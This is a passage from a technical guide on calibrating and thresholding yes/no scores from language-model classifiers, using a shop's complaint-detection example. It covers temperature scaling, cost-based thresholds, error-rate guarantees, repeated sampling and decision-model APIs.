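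On the log-odds scale, this is a fixed shift. With p for the share of complaints in the sample and r for the real share:

new log-odds = log-odds + ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

For the example, the log-odds are 2.75, the shift is −4.60 and the result is −1.84, which again gives 0.14.

| Real share of complaints | What 0.94 becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
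| 1% | 0.14 |

The formula assumes that only the proportion of complaints has changed. Within each group, complaints and other messages, the distribution of scores must be the same as in the sample. This fails if the shop filled the non-complaint half of its sample with difficult cases, such as polite questions about late parcels. Ordinary messages would mostly be easier and score lower, so fewer of them would reach 0.94. The true chance that a message with that score is a complaint would then be higher than 0.14.

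The shop also needs a random sample to estimate the real share of complaints. If it finds ten complaints among 1,000 random messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the score of 0.94 would shift to between 0.07 and 0.22. If the shop fitted its correction on a random sample, the offset already reflects the real share, and applying the shift would count it twice.

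### Fitting a temperature when the scores are hidden

All these corrections need the yes-scores, which are unavailable for some models. In September 2026, Plaud and colleagues developed a method that fits a temperature from ordinary yes/no answers, with one request for each labelled case.

It relies on the `logit_bias` setting, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks a token. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so to find out whether a message scores at least 0.9, the shop subtracts 2.20 from the logit of "Yes" and sets the temperature to 0. The kettle message has a score of 0.93 and log-odds of 2.59, so the logit of "Yes" is still 0.39 higher than that of "No", and the model answers "Yes". A message with a score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the model now answers "No". Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both answer tokens, which stops the model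 from writing anything else. They checked the method on 4,000 requests to models whose probabilities they could read, and the answer was right every time.

Repeating this with different thresholds would eventually reveal the score, but it takes several requests per message. Plaud and colleagues instead draw one random threshold t for each labelled case and estimate that case's log loss for any temperature T:

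estimate = ln(2) + (q − y) × (b − h) / (T × g × t × (1 − t))

Here q is the threshold after temperature scaling, y is 1 if the true answer is yes, b is 1 if the model answered yes, h is 1 if t is at most 0.5, and g is the probability density with which t was drawn. When the model gives the same answer that a score of 0.5 would have produced, b − h is zero and the estimate is ln(2), the log loss of a score of 0.5. The estimate depends on T only for the other answers, which show that the threshold lies between 0.5 and the model's score. A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates average to the exact log loss over all possible thresholds. The shop then picks the T with the lowest total estimate, without sending more requests.

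If thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, few fall close to either end, where overconfident scores are, and the estimates become very noisy. Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more of them near 0 and 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores on BoolQ are especially extreme, this reduced the typical error of the estimated log loss from about 1.15 to 0.26.

Temperatures were fitted on 1,024 labelled questions from BoolQ and from MMLU, where each question produced four true/false requests. On average across four open-weight models, the method achieved over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling gives when scores are visible. Matching that result by first reconstructing each score took five or six requests per case.

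Their experiments did not include a GPT model, and the method works only if the API accepts `logit_bias`. They fitted only a temperature, which would not correct a lean towards yes, although their proof also covers formulas with an offset. The method also doesn't reveal each message's score. If the API lets users set the temperature, the shop can set it to the fitted T and sample several answers for each message. With a T of 2.5, a message with a hidden score of 0.999 would get "Yes" in about 94% of replies.

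## Choosing and reporting a threshold

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the shop must still decide whether a clerk should read a message that has a 20% chance of being a complaint. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, similarly separates estimating the chance of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

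### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose that a false positive costs the shop an amount F, a missed complaint costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a message has a probability p of being a complaint, flagging it costs (1 − p) × F on average and ignoring it costs p × M. Flagging is at least as good as ignoring when

(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ F / (F + M)

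If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, so the shop should flag many messages that are probably not complaints. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, and if a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 0.90.

The shop can choose a threshold without exact amounts of money by deciding how many harmless messages a clerk should be willing to read to find one more complaint. If it decides on nine, the threshold is 0.10, because on average one in ten messages with that score is a complaint.

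*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula for cases where correct decisions also have costs. The threshold is a / (a + b), where a is the cost of flagging a harmless message minus the cost of ignoring it, and b is the cost of ignoring a complaint minus the cost of flagging it. If reading any flagged message costs €1 of a clerk's time and a missed complaint costs €10, the threshold is (1 − 0) / ((1 − 0) + (10 − 1)) = 0.10.

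It is easy to forget that correct decisions can have costs too. The clerk's time costs €1 even when the message is a complaint, and leaving that out would give a threshold of 1/11, or 0.09. Elkan found a similar mistake in the cost table of a well-known dataset on German bank loans. In the table, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

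Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 0.40, but a $1,000 payment if it is at least 0.04. The shop could use a lower threshold for customers with expensive orders.

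### The effect of overconfidence

The cost formula requires calibrated probabilities. If the raw log-odds are four times too large, the shop has to multiply the log-odds of its threshold by four. A threshold of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.20, so the matching raw threshold has log-odds of −8.79, a score of about 0.00015.

If the shop instead applies 0.10 directly to the raw scores, it flags messages with raw log-odds of at least −2.20. A message at that threshold has true log-odds of a quarter of this, −0.55, or a probability of about 0.37.

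| Intended threshold | Matching raw score | Actual probability if applied to raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00015 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.99985 | 0.63 |

The mistake can triple the total loss. If 100 messages each have a 25% chance of being a complaint, flagging them all produces 75 false positives, for a loss of 75 if each counts as 1. Flagging none of them misses 25 complaints, for a loss of 225 if each counts as 9. Applying the threshold of 0.10 to the raw probabilities leaves all 100 unflagged.

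Stretching the log-odds does not change the order of the cases, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged as long as the scores keep their full precision. This curve shows the share of complaints caught and the share of other messages flagged at every possible threshold. Every trade-off that calibrated scores would offer is still available, but at a different threshold. Elkan noticed the same pattern in naive Bayes, an older kind of classifier whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but in the right order, and suggested finding the threshold by experiment.

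### Default thresholds and shared cutoffs

A program that takes the model's more probable answer uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) tested this default on medical images. They asked MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, about one finding at a time and calculated its yes-score. For chest X-rays, they used 234 images to choose a threshold for each finding and 668 others to test it. Sensitivity is the share of true yes cases that the model labels yes, and specificity is the share of true no cases that it labels no.

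| Statement | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | Chosen threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormal finding | 0.000 and 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.945 and 0.696 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.700 and 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 and 0.792 |
| Medical devices present | 0.994 and 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 and 0.819 |

At the default threshold, the model identified none of the normal X-rays, although its AUC for this question was 0.921. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings. The prompt may partly explain this lean towards "no", since it told the model to answer no if the image was inconclusive.

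Changing the threshold cannot help if the model ranks cases badly. MedGemma 27B had an AUC of 0.494 for detecting signs of glaucoma in photographs of the retina, which is no better than chance, so no threshold would have been useful.

Comparing two models at the same cutoff can be just as misleading. Suppose two models rank messages identically, but one is calibrated and the other's log-odds are four times too large. At a cutoff of 0.9, the calibrated model flags messages with at least a 90% chance of being complaints, while the overconfident one flags those with at least a 63% chance. The overconfident model catches more complaints and raises more false alarms, so the two look different even though they rank messages equally well. A fair comparison uses a separate threshold for each model, such as the one at which it flags 5% of harmless messages.

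A cutoff that sounds strict, such as 0.8, may exclude few answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues had seven models grade students' answers. They took confidence scores from token probabilities and from the models' own statements, and 86% of the scores were above 0.8. They recommend setting thresholds relative to the scores each model gives. But the scores differ so little between right and wrong grades that even the best threshold may achieve little. Using the larger models' token probabilities, and allowing at most 10% of accepted grades to be wrong, the models could grade an average of 0%, 20% and 1% of the answers in the three datasets.

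### Rounded scores and fixed grids

A threshold can separate two cases only if their stored scores differ. Rounding to two decimal places turns every score of 0.995 or more into 1.00, which merges all cases with log-odds above about 5.3. Similarly, all cases with log-odds below about −5.3 get a score of 0.00. If the shop needs a raw threshold of 0.00015, it can't apply it to scores rounded this way.

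Software that searches a fixed grid of thresholds has a similar problem, even if the scores are exact. scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV*, a standard tool for choosing a threshold, tries 100 values by default. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the lowest one above 0 is about 0.01. When the log-odds are four times too large, a score of 0.01 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.24, so the search can't find the threshold the shop needs. The tool accepts a list of thresholds, so the shop can supply the scores that occur in its data, or it can search on the log-odds.

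*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed study of this problem. It tested nine models on three sets of yes/no questions: general reading comprehension, medical research, and whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the 27 pairs of model and dataset produced too many unreadable replies, which left 25. In this study, the threshold applies to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and a person handles every case below it.

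The study compared seven ways of constructing a score.

| Score | Calls per case |
|---|---|
| The confidence the model states, converted to a class probability | 1 |
| Average of its scores on ten sub-questions | 10 |
| Average of its scores on ten paraphrases of the question | 10 |
| Sub-question scores combined by logistic regression | 10 |
| The same, followed by temperature scaling | 10 |
| Paraphrase scores combined by logistic regression | 10 |
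| The three most useful sub-questions, as a theoretical best case | 3 |

Stated confidences ranked cases well, but a typical model used only six confidence levels, and 58% of cases shared the most common one. Usually, no threshold would automate exactly 70% of cases. The temperature-scaled sub-question scores had 228 levels in a typical pair, and only 3% of cases shared the most common one.

More levels did not reliably improve ranking. Combining sub-questions by regression ranked cases better than stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 pairs, and combining paraphrases did so in 9. The gains were mostly in weaker models, and some strong models got worse. Asking for three decimal places added only noise and worsened the ranking in all six pairs where the researchers tried it.

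The study had token probabilities for only two models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, which it examined separately from the seven constructions. These probabilities ranked cases slightly better than stated confidences did, but most were above 0.99. The temperatures that best corrected them ranged from 1.9 to 6.8, so the factor of four in the example above is realistic.

Temperature scaling seemed to raise GPT-4o mini's coverage, the share of cases the model could handle automatically with at most 5% errors. In the study, coverage rose from between 0% and 5% to between 63% and 75%.

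This gain came entirely from the grid of thresholds. The researchers tried 200 equally spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and the highest one below 1 was about 0.995. Too many answers with raw scores above it were wrong, and the grid had no threshold that could separate the safer ones. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 4 would move this threshold from raw log-odds of about 5.3 to about 21, so the grid could separate answers with raw scores much closer to 1. With exact scores and unrestricted thresholds, temperature scaling changes neither the ranking nor the coverage.

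The coverage figures are also optimistic because the study chose each best threshold using the test answers. Its advice to apply temperature scaling is sensible for anyone who has to use rounded scores or a fixed set of thresholds, but users who store log-odds can get the same coverage without scaling.

### Ties and nearly binary scores

Exact storage doesn't help if the model gives many cases the same score. A fixed threshold treats all tied cases alike, so moving it past their score changes all of those decisions at once. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to state the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10. The researchers chose thresholds on one set of emails to keep false positives to 1%, then measured 4.0% for Claude and 1.5% for GPT-4o on new emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic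 regression led to exactly the same decisions because neither can split a tie.

A stricter threshold lowered GPT-4o's false positive rate to 0.1%, but the share of unwanted emails it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Breaking ties at random would have allowed a threshold between the original and the stricter one, but the decision on about one email in six would have depended on a random number, so the same email could be treated differently on different days.

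Token probabilities usually have many more levels, but for some models, small changes to the threshold have little effect. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), models judged whether to admit records to an AI agent's memory. The Gemma and Llama models gave scores so close to 0 or 1 that the researchers used the more probable answer instead of tuning a threshold. Tuning was essential for Qwen because its default threshold admitted 96% to 99% of the records it should have rejected. Only 2 of 400 records had log-odds between −1 and 1, so moving the threshold slightly from 0.5 would have changed almost nothing.

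Another limit is that OpenAI's API lists only 20 tokens. If "Yes" isn't among them, the shop knows only an upper bound on the message's log-odds. If that bound is −7 and the threshold is −8.8, the message could be on either side of the threshold, so the shop should treat it as undecided.

Gaps between scores can also lead to incorrect error rates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined a published test of safety filters for AI agents. The test's software had estimated error rates by drawing straight lines between neighbouring thresholds. For a classifier with a single yes/no split, it reported a false positive rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the errors directly gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. Each of the 21 configurations had at least one incorrect reported rate. The safe method is to apply the exact rule the finished system will use and count the mistakes.

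### Choosing a threshold on labelled messages

The shop can also find a threshold without correcting the scores first. It tries each observed score as the threshold and adds up the cost of the mistakes. For the ten labelled messages in the previous section, with misses costing 9 and false positives costing 1, the results are:

| Raw threshold | False positives | Missed complaints | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
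| 0.9994 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The best threshold is 0.35, but any threshold above 0.02 and up to 0.35 leads to the same decisions. More labels would narrow this range. The result depends heavily on a few messages. Without message 7, the complaint that scores 0.35, the best threshold would be 0.95. A calibration correction uses all the labels and lets the shop change its costs later without choosing a new threshold from scratch, but its curve may have the wrong shape around the probability where the decision changes. A good approach is therefore to fit Platt scaling, apply the threshold from the cost formula, and check on labelled messages whether nearby thresholds would have been much cheaper.

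As with a calibration correction, the shop needs one set of messages for choosing the threshold (the tuning set) and another for measuring its errors (the test set). If labels are scarce, the shop can split its messages into groups and use each group in turn as the test set, as *Memory Is a Derivation* did with whole conversations. The shop should likewise keep all of a customer's messages in the same group, because they tend to resemble each other.

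Many tools choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as Wienholt and colleagues did. scikit-learn's default, balanced accuracy, is half that sum, so it selects the same threshold. This criterion implicitly sets how much a miss counts relative to a false positive. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are complaints. One percentage point of sensitivity is then 5 complaints, and one point of specificity is 95 harmless messages. The criterion weights these equally, so one miss counts as much as 19 false positives. If the shop wants a different ratio, it should enter its own weights for the two errors.

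Another approach is to set a minimum for one measure and choose the threshold that gives the best result on another. Someone screening research papers might require a recall (another name for sensitivity) of at least 95%, then choose the threshold with the highest precision, the share of flagged papers that are relevant. Precision depends strongly on how common the positive class is. In tests by Bista and colleagues, a smaller language model trained to detect unwanted email had a precision of 99.2% when about half the emails were unwanted, but 70.7% at the same threshold when only 2% were. The shop should therefore calculate precision for its usual share of complaints, not for a balanced test set.

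The shop should judge prompts by the same target. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed 5% false positives. On new images from the same dataset, prompts chosen for this target caught 30.7% of unsafe images, while prompts chosen for low log loss caught 17.2%, with similar false positive rates.

### Keeping false positives under a limit

Sometimes the limit on false alarms is set first, because the clerks can only read so many harmless messages. Choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 10 of 1,000 labelled non-complaints does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate within 1%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%. The true rate exceeded the limit for about half of the thresholds, and cross-validation did no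 better.

They solve this by allowing fewer false positives in the tuning set. If the threshold flags m of n non-complaints, the chance that its true false positive rate exceeds the limit α is at most the probability of getting m or fewer successes in n independent trials, each with success probability α. The shop chooses the largest m that keeps this chance below 5%.

Bista and colleagues used conformal prediction, which has a weaker guarantee. It flags a message if (1 + the number of tuning non-complaints that score at least as high as the message) / (n + 1) is at most α. This keeps the false positive rate within the limit on average over possible tuning sets, but the rate for a particular threshold can still exceed it. The table compares the rules for a limit of 1% and 1,000 non-complaints without tied scores.

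| Rule | False positives allowed in the tuning set | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of at most 1% | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal prediction | 9 | 46% |
| Tong and colleagues | 4 | 3% |

None of these guarantees holds if the new messages differ from the tuning set. When Weng and colleagues applied their thresholds for 5% false positives to a second dataset, the average false positive rate was between 16.2% and 17.4%. Calibrating the scores on the first dataset did not help, as the rates were then 17.4% and 19.5%. In *DACTYL* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-written text, one detector's threshold for 5% false positives produced a rate above 90% on another dataset.

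### How many cases a low error rate requires

Each error rate estimated from the test set should come with a confidence interval. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap. A program draws messages from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and calculates the error rate on that set. It repeats both steps thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the error rates. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues drew students instead of single answers, keeping each student's answers together, because one student's answers are not independent. The shop can likewise draw customers instead of single messages.

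The bootstrap fails when the test set contains no errors. Every new set then also has none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however few messages the shop tested.

A direct calculation avoids this. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false positives among n non-complaints would be 0.99ⁿ. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

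n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

So the shop needs 299 non-complaints with no false positives. With only 100 non-complaints, it would see no false positives 37% of the time even if the true rate were 1%. Any false positive raises the number required.

| False positives in the test | Non-complaints needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Tong and colleagues use the same formula for the minimum size of a tuning set. With 299 non-complaints, their method sets the threshold just above the highest score among them.

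Misses are harder to measure because complaints are rare. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of complaints, the shop needs a sample of 59 complaints with no misses. If 1% of messages are complaints, it would have to label about 5,900 random messages to find that many. It can't save work by labelling only the flagged messages, because the misses are all among the others.

### Checking again after a change

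A threshold applies only to one combination of model, prompt and scoring method. Bista and colleagues recommend fixing all three before choosing the threshold and, after any change, scoring fresh examples and choosing it again. Even a better model can make an old threshold wrong. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a more accurate version of its free service for detecting harmful content, with scores newly calibrated to reflect the likelihood of a match. A developer who kept an old threshold would have been applying it to scores with a different meaning. OpenAI warns in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

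The shop should keep a fixed set of labelled messages and score it again after every change to the model or prompt. A fixed set won't show changes in what customers write, so the shop also needs to label a fresh random sample from time to time.

### What an evaluation report should state

A reader needs enough detail to apply the same rule and to judge whether the results would hold for other messages. The shop's numbers in the example are invented.

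| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, reasoning effort "none", October 2026 |
| Prompt | Full text, including the definition of a complaint |
| Score | Log-odds of all listed spellings of yes against no, unrounded |
| Unusable scores | 14 messages with an answer mass below 0.90, sent to a clerk and excluded from the results below |
| Decision rule | Flag if the log-odds are at least −3.2 |
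| Reason for the threshold | Lowest total cost, with a miss nine times as costly as a false positive |
| Tuning set | 1,500 random messages from August, 80 of them complaints |
| Test set | 2,000 random messages from September with usable scores, 100 of them complaints, none from customers in the tuning set |
| Complaints caught | 92 of 100 (95% interval: 85% to 96%) |
| False positives | 57 of 1,900, or 3.0% (2.3% to 3.9%) |
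| Precision | 92 of 149, or 62% (54% to 69%), when 5% of messages are complaints |
| Total cost | 129, compared with 289 at the default threshold of 0.5 |
| Ties | 143 different scores; the most common one covers 4% of messages |
| Next check | After any change of model or prompt, and every three months |

The counts matter more than the percentages because a reader can calculate any other measure or interval from them. If the report compares several models, it should also give the share of complaints each one catches at the same false positive rates, such as the 1%, 5% and 10% limits that Weng and colleagues used.

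## Getting a probability without token probabilities

The shop cannot calculate a yes-score with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's API returns no log probabilities for that model. It can instead ask the model to write down a probability, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or switch to a decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. With any of these methods, it still has to check the probabilities against labelled messages.

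### Asking for a stated probability

Getting a stated probability takes one request, such as "What is the probability that this message is a complaint? Reply with a number from 0 to 1." The wording matters because if the shop asks "How confident are you?" instead, a model whose answer is "no" may reply 0.95, meaning a 95% probability that the message is not a complaint.

Asking for a number for each answer avoids that confusion. Chen and colleagues did this in System1-Arena with seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They asked each model to return a number for every option in JSON, then divided each number by the total. If a model gives 0.8 to yes and 0.3 to no, the probability of yes is 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73. They counted a missing option as 0, which in a yes/no question makes the probability of the other answer exactly 1. The shop would do better to treat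 a missing option as an error and ask again.

Models state only a few distinct probabilities. A typical model in the score-granularity study used only six values, so many messages will get the same probability. If the model has already labelled the message, the shop should ask for the probability in a new conversation, because models overrate answers that appear in their own turn.

### When calibration and ranking favour different methods

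Two studies of stated probabilities seem to contradict each other. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than the probabilities with which it gave its answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac et al., 2025) tested models on medical exam questions and found that GPT-4o's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.68 for its stated confidence.

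Both results can hold at once, because the first is about calibration and the second about ranking. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and produces both kinds of score:

| | Stated probability | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.90 on 60 answers, 54 right | 0.999 on 80 answers, 76 right |
| Lower score | 0.65 on 40 answers, 26 right | 0.97 on 20 answers, 4 right |
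| Calibration error | 0 | 0.193 |
| AUC for right against wrong | 0.688 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.191 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.145 | 0.070 |

The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and the token probabilities are far too high. But answers with the lower token probability, 0.97, are right only one time in five. Once the shop has labels, it can replace 0.999 with 0.95 and 0.97 with 0.20, which makes the token probabilities a much better score than the stated ones. No correction can do the same for the stated probabilities, because they mix right and wrong answers at both levels.

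The shop should therefore prefer the method that is more likely to be calibrated if it has no labels, and the one that ranks better if it has a few hundred, because it can use them to correct that method's probabilities.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones differ widely in how well they state probabilities. Chen and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison, described below.

### Counting repeated answers

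If the model does not reason before answering, the share of "Yes" among its replies estimates the yes-score. With k yes answers among n usable replies:

estimate = k / n

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true yes-score, which the shop replaces with its estimate in practice. If p is 0.9 and the shop asks 20 times, the standard error is √(0.09 / 20) = 0.067. An estimate of 0.9 could easily come from a true score of 0.8 or 0.97.

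| Replies | Standard error at 0.9 | Possible scores | True score is probably above this if every reply is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.134 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 21 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 101 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 1,001 | 0.997 |

The last column gives the lowest true score that would produce all yes answers at least 5% of the time.

Halving the error takes four times as many requests. The method also works worst near 0 and 1, where most of an overconfident model's scores fall. A message with a true score of 0.99 gets 20 yes answers out of 20 about 82% of the time, and one with a score of 0.999 does so 98% of the time. The shop would then see 1.00 for both and lose the differences between extreme scores that make log probabilities useful for ranking.

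An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 also has infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, which gives (k + 1) / (n + 2). Twenty yes answers out of twenty then give 21/22, or 0.955, with log-odds of 3.04. This keeps the log-odds finite, but tied estimates stay tied.

Sampling also reproduces the model's overconfidence. If post-training has moved a message's yes-score from 0.70 to 0.992, about 99 in 100 replies will be yes. The shop would learn that the model is consistent, but would still need labels to measure how often its answers are right.

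The shop must not set the temperature to 0, because the replies would then be almost identical. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's changelog, so the shop cannot correct that model's overconfidence by sampling at a higher temperature.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model usually reaches its conclusion before it writes "Yes" or "No". The answer token then mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even when the message was borderline. The uncertainty is instead in the chance that another run of reasoning would reach a different conclusion.

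The yes-score for the message is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(yes) = sum over reasoning texts r of P(r) × P(yes after r)

Suppose the shop sends "The kettle came today, a week later than you promised" to a reasoning model ten times. In seven runs, the model classifies the message as a complaint, and the final probability of "Yes" is 0.999. In the other three, it classifies the message as only a statement of fact, and the probability is 0.002. Each run alone shows near certainty, but the average probability is 0.70.

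As with paraphrases, the shop should average the probabilities, which gives 0.70 here, and not the log-odds, which would give 0.95. Nearly every final probability is close to 0 or 1, so the fraction of yes answers is also 0.70. The shop therefore loses very little useful information when a reasoning model's log probabilities are unavailable. The standard error is the same as for any repeated sampling, about 0.14 for ten runs and a score of 0.70.

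Chen and colleagues tested the first half of this argument. They gave four open-weight models different limits on reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens per question, and measured accuracy and the Brier score. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B were:

| | No reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Average confidence in the chosen option | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.391 | 0.430 |

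Reasoning made the model more accurate but its probabilities worse, as the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 to 22 percentage points. With a limit of 128 tokens, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Google's DiffusionGemma from 69.7% to 56.3%. With 2,048 tokens, all four models were more accurate than without reasoning.

This applies to some models more than others. Müller and colleagues found that after long reasoning, final probabilities stayed more spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 than in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

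Chen and colleagues made one run per request, so they did not test whether averaging over runs repairs the damage. The mathematics guarantees some improvement. If s is the score from one run and y is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, then

average of (s − y)² = (average s − y)² + variance of s between runs

If we treat the late kettle's scores as 1 and 0, their variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the message is a complaint, a single run has an average Brier score of 0.30, and the averaged score has 0.09. If it isn't, a single run averages 0.70, and the averaged score has 0.49. In both cases, averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.21, which is the variance. The gain therefore depends on how often the runs disagree. If a model always reaches the same wrong conclusion, the variance is zero, and extra runs cost money without improving the score.

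Averaging doesn't guarantee calibration either. Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that a model will be calibrated only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, which a reasoning model often can't do.

Cost is the main obstacle to asking repeatedly. In System1-Arena, GPT-6 Astra cost $15.05 per 1,000 requests at its lowest reasoning effort. At that rate, asking once about each of 10,000 messages would cost about $150, and asking 20 times would cost about $3,000. The shop could save money by using a cheaper model for every message and asking Astra several times about only the borderline ones.

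### What decision models return

Decision models became widely known on 14 September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), written by TypeSafe's founder, presents Jev as a model for making decisions inside software. A developer sends Jev some text, called the state, with one or more questions and their allowed answers. Jev returns numbers and cannot generate text.

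OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which entered beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October. It uses GPT-6 Luna and accepts images as well as text. Google has a decision model called Gemini Decision 1, and Microsoft, Perplexity, Cloudflare and Liquid have released others.

Jev and OpenAI's API have the same three question types, as Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, points out, though some of the names differ.

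| Task | Name in Jev | Name in OpenAI's API | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true | Noul | Predicate | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| Pick one of several options | Choice | Choice | A probability for each option |
| Rate something on ordered levels | Score | Score | A rating on the scale |

The shop needs the "Noul" type. The name is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution for events with two outcomes, according to Willison (2026) in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. The number this type returns is already the probability of yes, so the shop doesn't have to find the answer token, add up the probabilities of its different spellings or calculate the answer mass.

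Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, shows what the scores look like for a task very close to the shop's. Levin, who writes for a database company, wrote 20 short support tickets, labelled ten of them as billing, and had Gemini Decision 1 judge each one. These are five of the results:

| Ticket | Levin's label | Probability of billing |
|---|---|---|
| Charged twice for an invoice | Billing | 0.974 |
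| Logged out, and the card on file shows an error | Billing | 0.853 |
| Asks what happens to users above the plan's limit | Billing | 0.415 |
| Finance team needs last year's statements | Billing | 0.406 |
| Wants to move the account to a different company | Other | 0.280 |

The scores are much less extreme than typical yes-scores from GPT models, and the doubtful tickets are in the middle. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss two of the ten billing tickets, while 0.40 would catch them all. Levin warns that 20 tickets are too few to choose a real threshold and recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 of each class.

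For the ticket about the card, Gemini Decision 1 returned 0.8528589448473877 as both the probability of yes and the "confidence". The two fields match when the answer is yes but may differ when it is no, so the shop should store the probability of yes.

Decision models can also saturate. Willison asked OpenAI's API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and got a probability of 0.0. The shop can't calculate log-odds from a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it would have to replace these with values such as 0.0001 and 0.9999 before fitting Platt scaling.

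These services let a user ask about one message in several ways with a single request. OpenAI's API accepts up to 400 questions per request, and Jev evaluates its questions in parallel, so a request with many questions takes about as long as a request with one. The shop could send each message once, with three paraphrases of the complaint question and its negation, and average the results. With an ordinary chat model, that would take four requests.

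### What providers disclose

TypeSafe has published little about how Jev arrives at its probabilities. Almeida's launch post mentions a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which is meant to produce calibrated probabilities rather than the replies people prefer, the goal of ordinary reward training. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that TypeSafe had released neither the model's weights nor a model card, the usual document on a model's training and limits. It adds that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. The shop therefore needs ordinary code for a question such as "Is this parcel more than ten days late?"

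Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to work out Jev's design from about 10,000 requests. According to Hume, Jev keeps the knowledge of a pretrained language model but reads the probabilities directly from its internal representations, after training them against outcomes. This is plausible, but an outsider can only infer it from how the service behaves.

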